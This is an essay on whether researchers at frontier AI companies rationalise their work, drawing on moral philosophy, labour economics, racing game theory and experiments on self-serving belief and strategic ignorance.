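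The integrity argument applies to people who already object to the work, and many AI researchers don't. Dana, the invented researcher who loves training language models, has built her life around it. She could even use Williams's argument to defend the work, saying that she would betray herself if she gave it up because of somebody's risk estimate.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) accepted that consequences should decide the matter, but argued that people who use this excuse usually leave out most of them. If George refused the job, he could look for useful research, which his keener rival probably would not do. Refusing on principle would also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among other chemists, whereas a rejected candidate would only complain about the shortage of jobs. George could also campaign against the laboratory without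 looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and worked as slowly as he could without being sacked, he would have to deceive his colleagues every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

Glover conceded that these side effects are not always enough to justify refusing the job. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might do best to take it. Few researchers at frontier AI companies are in that position. Most could easily find other work, and people notice when they leave, as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic showed. So the side effects should matter more in their decisions than in George's.

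Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Resignations could spiral in this way, with each one making the next less frightening. But Glover admitted that people can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will go. A spiral of resignations could also do harm if the worried staff left and their unworried colleagues stayed.

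Staying can also be criticised as unfair to researchers who give up money and interesting work to slow AI down, since those who stay benefit from the slower pace and keep their salaries. Glover thought that shirking is unfair only if it makes things harder for the others, as when one of several people pushing a car stops. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's teaching notes on Glover's essay, replies that shirking can be unfair even when it burdens nobody.

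### Small shares and certain replacements

People often confuse the excuse "my part is too small to matter" with "someone else would do my part". Glover answers the first with a story in which a hundred hungry bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral qualms, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of any one bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that someone who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm, even if nobody could detect their contribution.

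Applied to AI, this makes individual contributions quite large. If 1,000 researchers together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each brings it forward by nearly nine hours on average. Small probabilities also matter when the stakes are this large. Parfit (1984) observed in *Reasons and Persons* that a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If Dana's work raised the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, the expected toll in a world of eight billion people would be eight lives. But the same arithmetic applies equally to AI's benefits. If AI is going to cure most diseases, a nine-hour delay would also lead to deaths.

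Neither calculation refutes the claim that someone else would have done the work, as Parfit's example of the miners shows. A hundred men are trapped underground, and four people can raise the lift that saves them by standing on a platform. A fifth person could join the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The four would save the miners without help, so if the fifth joins them, ten people die unnecessarily. Dividing the credit equally would wrongly favour joining, because it credits the fifth person with twenty lives for joining and only ten for going elsewhere. An act should be judged by the difference between what happens if a person does it and what happens if they don't. By that standard the replacement argument is valid, because if Dana's leaving really would change nothing, her staying does no harm.

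The argument runs into trouble when everyone involved can make it. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Parfit argued in 1984 that each acted wrongly because together they killed him, but he later withdrew this answer. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) judges each gunman separately by what that gunman had reason to believe. A gunman who doesn't know about the other has every reason to think that his shot will kill. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely. When many people together cause the harm and holding back requires no sacrifice, each should hold back if there is any chance that enough others will, because doing so cannot make things worse and might make them better.

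The excuse still works for someone who is nearly certain that others will go ahead and who would lose something important by holding back. Most people who use it about AI can point to such a loss, but they have much less reason to be certain about what others will do. Two companies that each cite the other as their reason for racing are a little like the gunmen who agreed beforehand, because every public statement that the race is unstoppable gives the rival another reason to race.

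### How replaceable is one researcher?

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014), in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, applied supply and demand to how far other people fill the gap when a worker leaves. The paper was written for 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers that do good. The answer depends on two elasticities. The demand elasticity, e_d, is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when pay rises by 1 per cent. The supply elasticity, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows for the same pay rise.

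Suppose there are 100 researchers like Dana, with e_d at 0.5 and e_s at 1.5. These values are invented. When Dana leaves, employers compete for the remaining 99 and pay rises. It settles at 0.5 per cent above its old level, where the higher pay has attracted 0.75 of a new researcher and persuaded employers to do without 0.25 of one. In general, the share of a job that disappears when one worker withdraws is

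s = e_d / (e_d + e_s).

The newcomers may be better or worse at the work than Dana. If she produces p_own and a replacement produces p_replacement, the output lost is

p_own − (1 − s) × p_replacement.

With p_own at 1 and p_replacement at 0.8, the loss is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. If Dana left, other people would still do 60 per cent of her work, so "someone else will do it" is true of more than half of it, but the remaining 40 per cent would not get done. The other rows in the table use different invented values.

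| Case | e_d | e_s | s | p_replacement | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Dana, with a keener successor | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Engineer with common skills | 0.1 | 3 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Rare specialist | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.87 |

The second row shows the older chemist's argument about the keen rival. A keen successor makes up for much of the loss, but Dana's successors would have to be a third more productive than she is to cancel it. The formula also assumes that the company is mainly short of people. If it is short of chips instead, Dana's colleagues will take over her share of the computing and the loss will be smaller. Even if a perfect replacement starts three months after Dana leaves, some work will be three months late, which matters if the aim is to give safety research time to catch up.

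Supply-and-demand analysis works best for ordinary labour markets. According to the 80,000 Hours article, in highly specialised fields where an employer hires anyone who clears a high bar, one more suitable person can increase the number of people employed by almost one. By the same logic, losing a suitable person can reduce that number by almost one.

Frontier companies behave as if some of their researchers were very hard to replace. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer The New York Times reported that Meta had offered the researcher Matt Deitke about $250 million over four years. A company would not pay that much if it could hire someone equally good for $1 million. Researchers with such offers would contradict themselves if they told the company they were irreplaceable and then defended their work in public by saying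 that anybody could do it.

The contradiction can be resolved, however, because high pay shows that a researcher is hard for the *company* to replace, and is weaker evidence that they are hard for the field as a whole to replace. In a close race, reaching a result a month before a rival may be worth billions to a company but bring the technology to the world only a month sooner. The company may also be paying partly to keep the researcher away from competitors. High pay is also evidence only about the very few people who receive it. Most staff at a frontier company are probably closer to Dana or the ordinary engineer.

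AI systems that do research would change the calculation again, because if a model can do Dana's job, her employer can replace her by buying more computing power, and her leaving will hardly matter. Anyone who hopes to slow AI by withdrawing their labour therefore has more influence now than they will have later. The few people who decide what the automated researchers work on may gain influence, because each of their decisions will direct far more work. If Dana is helping to build the system that will replace her, that work belongs in the calculation too.

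People defend arms sales with the same argument. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls it the inconsequence argument. It holds that selling weapons to an oppressive regime can be permissible because the regime's victims would be no worse off than without the sale. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* distinguishes between exporters who will sell only if the sale is unlikely to make a difference and those who will sell regardless. Both can defend a sale by saying it makes no difference, but only the first kind uses that reason to decide whether to sell.

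The distinction is useful for spotting rationalisation. If Dana stays because she is replaceable, she should be troubled to learn that she isn't, or to be promoted to a job that only she can do. If she would celebrate the promotion, replaceability is not why she finds the work acceptable, though she might have another good reason. Economists have looked for this excuse in laboratory experiments, where they can control whether a replacement exists.

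### Races between companies and countries

Someone who accepts that the work is wrong, and so isn't rationalising, may still do it because refusing could cost them their job. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) describe developers who discover that their company's hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing it would make it perform worse, and managers are indifferent to complaints or threaten to replace whoever makes them. Society would do best if all developers refused, but any developer who refuses alone risks their job. The case is a composite of stories that developers told the three researchers at conferences, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

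Companies face the same dilemma, because a careful company can lose ground to a careless one. Strümke and her colleagues propose starting with developers, through a binding professional code like the one in medicine. The code would reduce the supply of willing replacements in the formula, so a manager who threatened to replace a developer could not find another who would do the job. But it is hard to see how the code would bind researchers in a country that had not adopted it, and no professional body oversees AI systems that do research.

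Whether companies or countries can hold back together depends on what each would gain by racing alone. In the two tables below, sides A and B each choose to race or to restrain themselves. The numbers are invented and show how good each result is for A. B faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

*Game 1: each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself*

| | B restrains itself | B races |
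|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 10 | 0 |
| **A races** | 8 | 4 |

*Game 2: racing alone pays best*

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 10 | 0 |
| **A races** | 12 | 4 |

In the first game A should do whatever it expects B to do. If q is the probability that B holds back, A can expect 10q from restraint and 8q + 4(1 − q) from racing, so A should hold back when q is above two thirds. If both sides think the race is inevitable, both will race and get 4, although neither wanted to race. If both are confident that the other will hold back, both will hold back and get 10. Either belief comes true when both sides hold it, so people who spread the belief that the race is inevitable help to make it true.

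The second game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, so a promise to hold back is worth little unless someone enforces it. A penalty of 3 for racing would cut the value of racing alone from 12 to 9, and holding back would then make sense for a side that thought the other at least 50% likely to do the same. A penalty of more than 4 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side did. If inspectors caught only half of those who raced, the penalties would have to be twice as large.

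More competitors make restraint harder even in the first game. Suppose that one company racing is enough to remove the benefit of restraint for the rest, and that each rival is 90 per cent likely to hold back. With three rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 73 per cent, so a company should hold back too. With four rivals, each still 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance falls to just under 66 per cent, which is below the two-thirds line, so the company should race.

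Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a similar result in *Racing to the Precipice*, which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, where each can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity, meaning how much each team would hate to see another win, can make a disaster more likely, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, knowing how capable the rivals are also increases the danger, because a leader who can see a competitor close behind has a reason to cut corners. A researcher who says "better us than China" is expressing enmity in this sense, which may be justified but still makes the race more dangerous in the model.

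Whether people racing to build AI face a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people are too quick to assume that they do. If the AI would probably kill whoever built it first, winning is worth little, and each side has a selfish reason to stop. Someone who gives a high chance of extinction and also says that rivals have too much to lose by stopping has to explain why the rivals would want to win. One possible answer is that the rivals don't believe in the danger, or that they think a one-in-ten risk is worth taking for the chance to rule the world.

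Grace also pointed out that societies have held back from technologies that offered large rewards, such as human cloning. Governments banned biological weapons in a treaty that came into force in 1975, but the Soviet Union signed it and ran a huge secret weapons programme anyway. Bans on AI would also have to withstand much stronger commercial pressure. Still, the examples refute the claim that if a technology is possible, someone will always build it on schedule.

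The claim about China needs separate evidence on how far behind Chinese companies are, whether they would slow down if American companies did, and how much of their progress comes from copying. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, the people who started OpenAI did not give China as their reason, and AI researchers began giving it only later, when worried people asked why they did the work. Rationalisation would explain this timing, but so would the fact that Chinese companies became serious competitors in the meantime. Fear of a German bomb played a similar part in the Manhattan Project, but the physicists had that fear from the start.

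### The careful company

The best defence of working at a frontier company is that a careful one makes a difference. It can study the most capable models, set an example for competitors, and argue for regulation with an authority that outsiders lack.

There is some evidence for the effect on competitors. Anthropic published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more capable models in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Amodei's "Race to the Top" predicts this kind of imitation. But governments and outside researchers were urging all three companies to adopt such policies at the time, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic influenced the other two.

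George would have helped by being slower than his rival. A careful AI company can't do that, because its influence depends on working about as fast as the people it was supposed to be better than. The benefit has to come from how it uses that influence, and has to be large enough to make up for the extra speed.

An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent without the careful company. The company has a 25 per cent chance of getting to powerful AI first, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. Its example also lowers the risk to 18 per cent if a competitor wins. The average risk is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 18 = 16 per cent, which is 4 percentage points lower than without the company. But the company has also intensified the race. If the extra haste adds 2 points to the risk whoever wins, the company has still made everyone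 safer, but if it adds 5, the company has made everyone less safe. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the people with the best information about them work for the companies.

Almost any founder can make this argument. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever later left OpenAI and set up Safe Superintelligence. Each new careful company is also one more competitor, so the case for a second or third is weaker than for the first, unless it is much more careful than the existing ones. An employee also has to show that their own work does good, because a company may do good on balance while one more capabilities researcher there mainly makes it faster.

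David Krueger objects to the related practice of judging an AI system by its "marginal risk", which is the danger it adds to what other companies have already built, and ignoring how dangerous the system is in itself. He compares this to a virus laboratory so badly run that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory would not become acceptable because another was just as sloppy. The standard also lets the total risk build up gradually. If ten companies each add 1 per cent to the risk in a month, the total goes up by 10 per cent, even though each company calls its own addition small.

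Krueger first argued that, with only three to ten frontier developers, one company's marginal risk must be at least a tenth of the total. A reader showed that this was wrong with an example in which each company has an 80 per cent chance of building a superintelligence, and the first to build one has only a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe.

| Companies trying | Chance that one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last company |
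|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Krueger accepted the correction. But it strengthens the objection to marginal risk, because the third company's contribution looks small precisely when the situation is nearly hopeless. As with Parfit's gunmen, each of the three could truthfully say that leaving alone would lower the risk by only 2.9 points, even though the risk would be gone if all three left together.

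Another reader complained that Krueger had missed the point, since people at companies like Anthropic believe they are improving the odds rather than making them only slightly worse. That is a fair description of the careful-company defence, and the marginal risk objection does not refute it. Krueger replied that the target was the official use of marginal risk and that individuals' reasons were a separate matter. One official use is in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

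### Attempts to change the game

People who wish they could stop, but believe they cannot safely do so alone, should be eager for an agreement under which everyone slows down together. *Making Sense of the Death Race* applies this test to researchers who invoke China, arguing that if they really thought both outcomes horrible, they would at least bring up a treaty. Few of them did when it was written. In July 2026 the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the tools that a joint slowdown would need. In the first game such tools would give each side grounds to trust the other, and in the second they would make it possible to catch cheats. The letter is weak evidence that its signatories are sincere, since signing took little effort and committed nobody to stop work.

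Amodei's September essay went further and called for the slowdown itself, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call. If the companies are in the first game, public statements like these could be enough to start a slowdown, because each leader learns that the others would prefer one. In the second game, every competitor would make the same statements and keep racing.

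Amodei wrote the November essay as if for the second game. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A compulsory wait puts a company at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary one, because its competitors have to wait too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would be writing rules to suit themselves. They might well benefit, but rules that protect their position can also slow the race.

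An American law would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan could therefore end the race among American companies but not the race between countries. It would also remove part of the replacement argument, because an engineer in San Francisco could no longer say that another American company, held by law to the same pace, would soon do the work instead. The engineer could make that claim only about China.

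## Laboratory experiments on self-serving belief

Laboratory experimenters can randomly give some ordinary people a stake in a conclusion, then compare their beliefs with those of people who have no such stake. If the two groups differ by more than chance would produce, the stake caused the difference, because experimenters assigned it regardless of people's job choices or prior knowledge. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on AI researchers by randomly assigning them to frontier companies.

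### Taking a side

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) simulated a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They randomly assigned 98 MBA students to act as plaintiff or defendant in a $100,000 claim, and gave everyone the same 27 pages of testimony and background. Each student guessed what a judge had awarded based on the same file, and earned a reward for a close guess. Each plaintiff then had half an hour to settle with a defendant. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and the students' winnings counted towards their course grades.

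The judge had awarded $30,560. Among the 26 pairs who negotiated without further instructions, the plaintiffs guessed $21,783 higher on average than the defendants, and 35 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. Across all 49 pairs, including 23 that tried out a remedy for the bias, the guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in the pairs that settled and $41,800 in those that did not. Bluffing is a poor explanation for these gaps, because the students gained from guessing accurately and paid for every delay.

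The bias seems to arise while people are reading, which *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes to selective evaluation of information. The paper reviews an experiment in which some students learned which side they were on before reading the file and others only afterwards. When students learned their role afterwards, the gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $18,600 to about $6,900, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 28 to 6 per cent. A new employee at a frontier company who first reads about AI risk after signing the contract is in the position of the students who knew their role beforehand, while someone who studied the arguments as a student, with no job in view, is closer to those who learned it afterwards.

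People adopt their side's view quickly. In an experiment by Spamann (2024), law students prepared to argue an assigned side of a mock Supreme Court case. After 40 minutes or less, more than half of those arguing for the petitioner, the party asking the court to overturn a ruling, predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of those on the other side. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students from twelve American law schools, describe this kind of overconfidence as the usual finding for lawyers and law students who take on a client's case.

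Clear facts usually limit the effect. Babcock and colleagues cite an older study of fair pay, in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and the other had worked ten. Participants thought the ten-hour worker deserved $35.24 if they were that worker themselves and $30.29 if it was somebody else, a difference of about $5. But *Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, recounts an experiment in which clear facts did not limit the effect. Participants playing a prosecutor or a defence lawyer watched the same video, which proved that the accused was guilty, but the defence lawyers still came to believe privately that their client was innocent. This poses a problem for Ziva Kunda's account, in which people need a plausible justification for what they want to believe, though the defence lawyers may have found one that the researchers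 didn't measure.

Money can bias people's judgement, as being assigned a side can. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues asked participants to advise a client on which of two investments to choose, and paid them a commission for recommending one of them. Some advisers learned which investment carried the commission before they assessed the pair, and others only afterwards. Those who knew beforehand recommended that investment more often. Both groups knew about the commission when they gave their advice, so a willingness to give dishonest advice for money would not alone explain the difference. Advisers who knew beforehand could form an opinion that suited their interests, whereas the others had already formed an honest one and would have had to knowingly contradict it.

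People can also keep an opinion after they stop being paid to express it. Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche described an experiment on this in a London School of Economics blog. Advisers compared three investments, the riskiest of which would appeal only to people who enjoy risk. About half recommended it when they received a bonus for doing so, compared with 4 per cent of advisers who had no bonus. After the bonus ended, those who had received it still recommended the risky investment far more often than the others did, and more of them chose it for themselves. Those who put their own money into it had probably come to believe in it. The researchers think the advisers kept recommending it because they wanted to see themselves as incorruptible, which would have been hard if they had changed their advice when the money stopped.

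Together, these two experiments complicate a test that people often apply to AI researchers, which is to ask whether they still believe in the work after they leave and have no more to gain. Many former employees do, which is good evidence that they were not lying, but a belief that began because it was convenient could also persist after the incentive is gone.

### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a comfortable belief by avoiding information that might disturb it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, the philosopher Kai Spiekermann calls it arguably the most influential paper on strategic ignorance in experimental economics. Participants chose between $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Only 26 per cent chose the $6.

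In a second version, the chooser still got $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but didn't know what the stranger would get. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and the chooser could find out which by clicking a button, for free. Of the 32 choosers, 44 per cent never clicked. In the half of the games where the $6 option left the stranger with $1, 63 per cent chose it, more than twice the share who had done so in the first version, when they knew what the stranger would get. If people cared only about how the money was divided, having to click a free button should not have changed much. Many of those who shared fairly in the first version seem to have done so to avoid feeling or looking selfish.

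The samples were tiny, but Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Their experiment was double-blind, which makes it harder to argue that participants were performing for the experimenter, and it controlled for other explanations of why people might not press the button.

Zachary Grossman's *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014) found that participants were much more likely to stay ignorant when doing so required no action. When they had to click to become informed, 45 per cent stayed ignorant. When they had to click either way, 25 per cent chose ignorance. When the information would appear unless they clicked to avoid it, only 3 per cent avoided it.

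At an AI company, engineers who never get round to opening the safety team's reports would therefore be much more common than engineers who ask to come off the mailing list. It is nearly impossible to tell from outside whether an engineer is avoiding the reports or is just busy. Spiekermann adds that people maintain biased beliefs much more easily when their peers share them, which agrees with Roland Bénabou's model of how denial spreads among colleagues.

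### Doctors and gifts

Most of these experiments used students and invented problems. In *Because I'm Worth It*, Sah and Loewenstein studied something closer to a real professional temptation. In 2009 they surveyed 301 American medical residents (qualified doctors still training in a speciality) about accepting gifts from the drug industry. They presented the survey as one about quality of life and values. Ten of the questions were about how acceptable various arrangements were, from company-sponsored teaching sessions to gifts for personal use.

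Each resident answered one of three randomly assigned versions. The first began with the questions about gifts. The second began with questions about the sacrifices of medical training, such as long hours, lack of sleep, low pay and debt. The third began with the questions about sacrifices, followed by one on whether the resident agreed with a view attributed to "some physicians", that stagnant salaries and rising debt justify taking gifts from the industry. The published percentages come from Carnegie Mellon University's *Bad Medicine*.

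| What came before the gift questions | Residents | Average acceptability (1 to 5) | Willing to accept gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 2.86 | 21.7% |
| Questions about sacrifices | 120 | 3.13 | 47.5% |
| Questions about sacrifices and a suggested rationalisation | 121 | 3.44 | 60.3% |

The effect looks larger in the percentages than in the averages. The average rose by a little over half a point on a five-point scale, but it crossed the midpoint, so a modest shift could have moved many residents from just below the midpoint to just above it.

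Most residents rejected the suggested rationalisation, yet they were the ones it influenced most. They found gifts much more acceptable after reading it than they would have otherwise, while residents who agreed with it thought gifts fairly acceptable whichever version of the survey they saw. The suggestion also raised the share of residents who agreed with it, to 47 per cent from about 31 per cent in the other two groups. This shift probably does not explain the result, because it would have moved the waverers out of the group that disagreed and left the firmest, which should have made the effect in that group smaller.

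Changing the answer options for a question about salary changed even the residents' sense of hardship. Some residents saw "$0 to $100,000" as the lowest option, which put them near the bottom of the scale. Others saw much lower brackets, which put them near the top. Half of the first group then described their working conditions as merely okay or worse, compared with 37 per cent of the second, although the two groups' actual pay was similar.

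The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence of rationalisation. Sah and Loewenstein measured what residents said about gifts, not whether they accepted any. Residents could also infer from the words "Some physicians believe" that respectable colleagues take gifts, which is some reason to think better of the practice, so they may have been conforming to their colleagues' views.

AI researchers on large salaries cannot easily plead poverty, so this excuse doesn't apply to them. But hearing other excuses may affect them in the same way. People who work at frontier companies hear reasons for carrying on all the time, from their chief executives, their colleagues and the press. If they resemble the residents, a researcher who finds "better us than China" unconvincing could still feel easier about the work for having heard it. In that case, researchers who reject an argument in an interview may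 still have been influenced by it.

### When someone else would do it

Dana, Weber and Kuang also tested the replacement argument. As Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) explains, two people each chose between a selfish option, which paid them $6 each and a third person $1, and an equal option, which paid all three $5. The third person got $1 only if both chose the selfish option. When two people shared the blame, 65 per cent chose selfishly, compared with 26 per cent of those who decided alone.

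In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech raised the moral stakes by having 787 participants in Germany decide whether to let a mouse be killed for money. The mice were healthy and would live for about two years if spared. When people decided alone, 46 per cent accepted €10 to have a mouse gassed. When a seller entrusted with a mouse bargained with a buyer over a price, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to let it die for €10 or less, and in a larger market 76 per cent were. Sellers in the larger market could reason that if they spared their mouse, somebody else would sell another at the same price.

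Other economists doubted that markets were to blame. Friedrich Breyer and Joachim Weimann warned against drawing policy conclusions from the result. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later repeated the experiment and found the same difference, but pointed out that the traders had made their decision repeatedly, while the people deciding alone had made it once. Their additional comparisons suggested that repetition, rather than trading, had weakened people's scruples. This is hardly more reassuring about AI, since researchers with doubts about their work also have to decide repeatedly whether to continue it.

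Falk, Szech and Michael Neuber then tested directly whether people are more willing to cause harm when their own choice may not decide the outcome. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), some participants chose alone whether to have one mouse killed in exchange for €10. Others chose in groups of eight, with eight mice at risk, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. Significantly more people agreed to the killing in the groups. A second experiment, with a charitable donation at stake instead of mice, gave the same result, and the effect grew when participants repeated it.

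Group members had reason to think their own choice was unlikely to matter, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of the other seven would take the money with the 46 per cent probability found among people deciding alone. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.54 to the seventh power, or about 1.3 per cent. The eighth person's refusal saves the eight mice only in that case, so refusing saves about 0.11 of a mouse on average. A person deciding alone saves a whole mouse for the same €10. Someone who would give up €10 for one mouse but not for a tenth of one would behave as the participants did, without any self-deception. Participants' beliefs about whether their choice would matter explained much of the difference between group and individual decisions, and the researchers checked those beliefs against the estimates of observers who had nothing at stake.

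The experiment therefore shows that the replacement argument changes what people do, but not whether they use it as an excuse. Evidence that it is an excuse would be people using the argument in some situations and ignoring it in others where it is just as true. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) found something like this in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*. They gave participants the chance to act selfishly in situations where another participant would do so if they held back. When a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, the presence of a replacement made no difference. When no such norm existed, people acted selfishly more often if someone else would do so in their place.

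The replacement argument doesn't itself explain this pattern, since the victim fares the same whether or not a norm forbids the harm. The norm seems to determine whether people allow themselves to use the argument. An AI researcher who faked safety test results and said a rival would have faked them anyway would persuade nobody, because scientists agree that fabricating data is wrong. But they don't agree about training a more powerful model. Some people in the field regard it as reckless, others as a duty, and most as an ordinary job. On Bartling and Özdemir's evidence, "someone else will build it" should affect behaviour most where there is no agreed norm.

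In a field without a settled norm, people may also honestly disagree about whether the act is wrong, and someone who thinks it only slightly wrong can reasonably let a small consideration decide the matter. The finding still predicts that if a strong norm against some kind of capabilities research took hold, researchers would stop citing replaceability to defend that research, even if they remained just as replaceable. The norm would have to hold among the people whose opinion they care about, because disapproval from outsiders may have little effect inside a company where staying on earns respect.

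### Intelligence and training

AI researchers may fail to notice their own biases even though they are unusually good at reasoning and many have read about cognitive biases. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied the tendency to think other people more biased than oneself. They described several well-known biases to students (482 in the first of two studies) and asked how prone they were to each, and how prone other people were. Most thought themselves less prone than others. Students with higher cognitive ability had the same blind spot, or a slightly larger one.

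The researchers also gave the students problems that reveal these biases, to see whether clever people are right to think they are less biased. Students without a blind spot did no better at avoiding the biases than the others. Babcock and colleagues found something similar when they warned people about self-serving bias before a negotiation. The warned negotiators expected the bias in their opponents but not in themselves, and they were as biased as those who had not been warned.

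Dan Kahan and colleagues argued in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that skill with numbers can make partisan bias worse. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented trial of a skin cream, in which 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream improved, as did 107 of the 128 who did not use it. Patients did better without the cream, with 84 per cent improving compared with 75 per cent of those who used it, but people may think the cream works because 223 is larger than 107. More numerate participants got the right answer more often.

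Other participants saw the same figures presented as a study of whether cities that banned concealed handguns had more or less crime. They were more likely to find the right answer when it fit their party's views on gun control. This gap was largest among the most numerate, at about 45 percentage points, compared with 25 among the least numerate. Kahan's explanation was that numerate people accepted the tempting answer when it suited them and did the division only when it didn't.

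This result became famous, and it would be worrying for a field full of mathematicians, but it has not replicated well. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication and did not find that bias grew with numeracy. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. It is safer to conclude that skill at reasoning doesn't protect people much from self-serving beliefs. There is little reason to think that it makes AI researchers more prone to them than other people.

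### A failed replication and the Bayesian objection

The most serious failure to replicate concerns cognitive dissonance. In the classic "induced compliance" experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. In theory, those who feel they chose to write it should shift further towards the essay's position than those who had no choice. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and found that choice made no significant difference to participants' attitudes.

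People who wrote against their own opinion ended up closer to the view they argued for than people who wrote about something neutral did. So arguing for a view may well move the writer towards it, but perhaps for a simpler reason than guilt, such as having spent time thinking of points in its favour. AI researchers are said to tell themselves that the race leaves them no choice because that belief relieves dissonance, but this explanation relies on the part of the theory that failed. An employee who drafts the company's public case for building AI could still come to believe it, whether or not they felt free to refuse the assignment.

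Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand accepted the experimental results but disputed their interpretation, arguing in 2020 that much of what psychologists call motivated reasoning could be sensible caution, like a physicist's suspicion of a perpetual motion machine. This is a newer form of the 1970s objection that the effects of prior beliefs can be mistaken for the effects of motives. In many experiments, people's prior beliefs match their motives, so the experimenter cannot tell which produced the result.

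Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities given new evidence, shows how large this effect can be. In an example with invented numbers, two researchers read a study reporting that a common training method makes models deceptive. Beforehand, the optimist thought this 10 per cent likely and the pessimist 90 per cent. Both assume that any such study has a 70 per cent chance of being sound, that a sound study is right nine times in ten, and that an unsound one is right half the time.

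| | Belief in the danger before | Chance that the study is sound, after reading it | Belief in the danger after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 46% | 28% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 79% | 97% |

The optimist now thinks the study is probably unsound, while the pessimist trusts it more than before. An observer could easily accuse either of motivated reasoning, yet both have followed the rule exactly. Both have also become more worried, and the optimist, despite doubting the study, has nearly tripled their estimate. Someone who finds fault with every alarming result and never becomes more alarmed cannot defend themselves this way, unless they think such studies are worthless as evidence and would say the same of reassuring ones.

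The objection is a serious problem for Kahan's results, since supporters and opponents of gun control came to the figures with different beliefs about guns. It hardly applies to the mock lawsuit, because a coin toss decided who was the plaintiff and both sides had read the same 27 pages. The commission experiments avoid it too, because they also assigned participants at random. But it applies fully to any attempt to infer motives from how AI researchers respond to evidence, because their prior beliefs were not randomly assigned.

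Jettinghoff discusses an attempt by Celniker and Ditto (2024) to avoid the problem. They asked people to judge the methods of politically contentious studies either before or after learning the results. People who had not seen the results rated the same methods as more rigorous. Jettinghoff accepts that this difference could still be rational, since a surprising result may be a sign of a mistake the researchers did not report.

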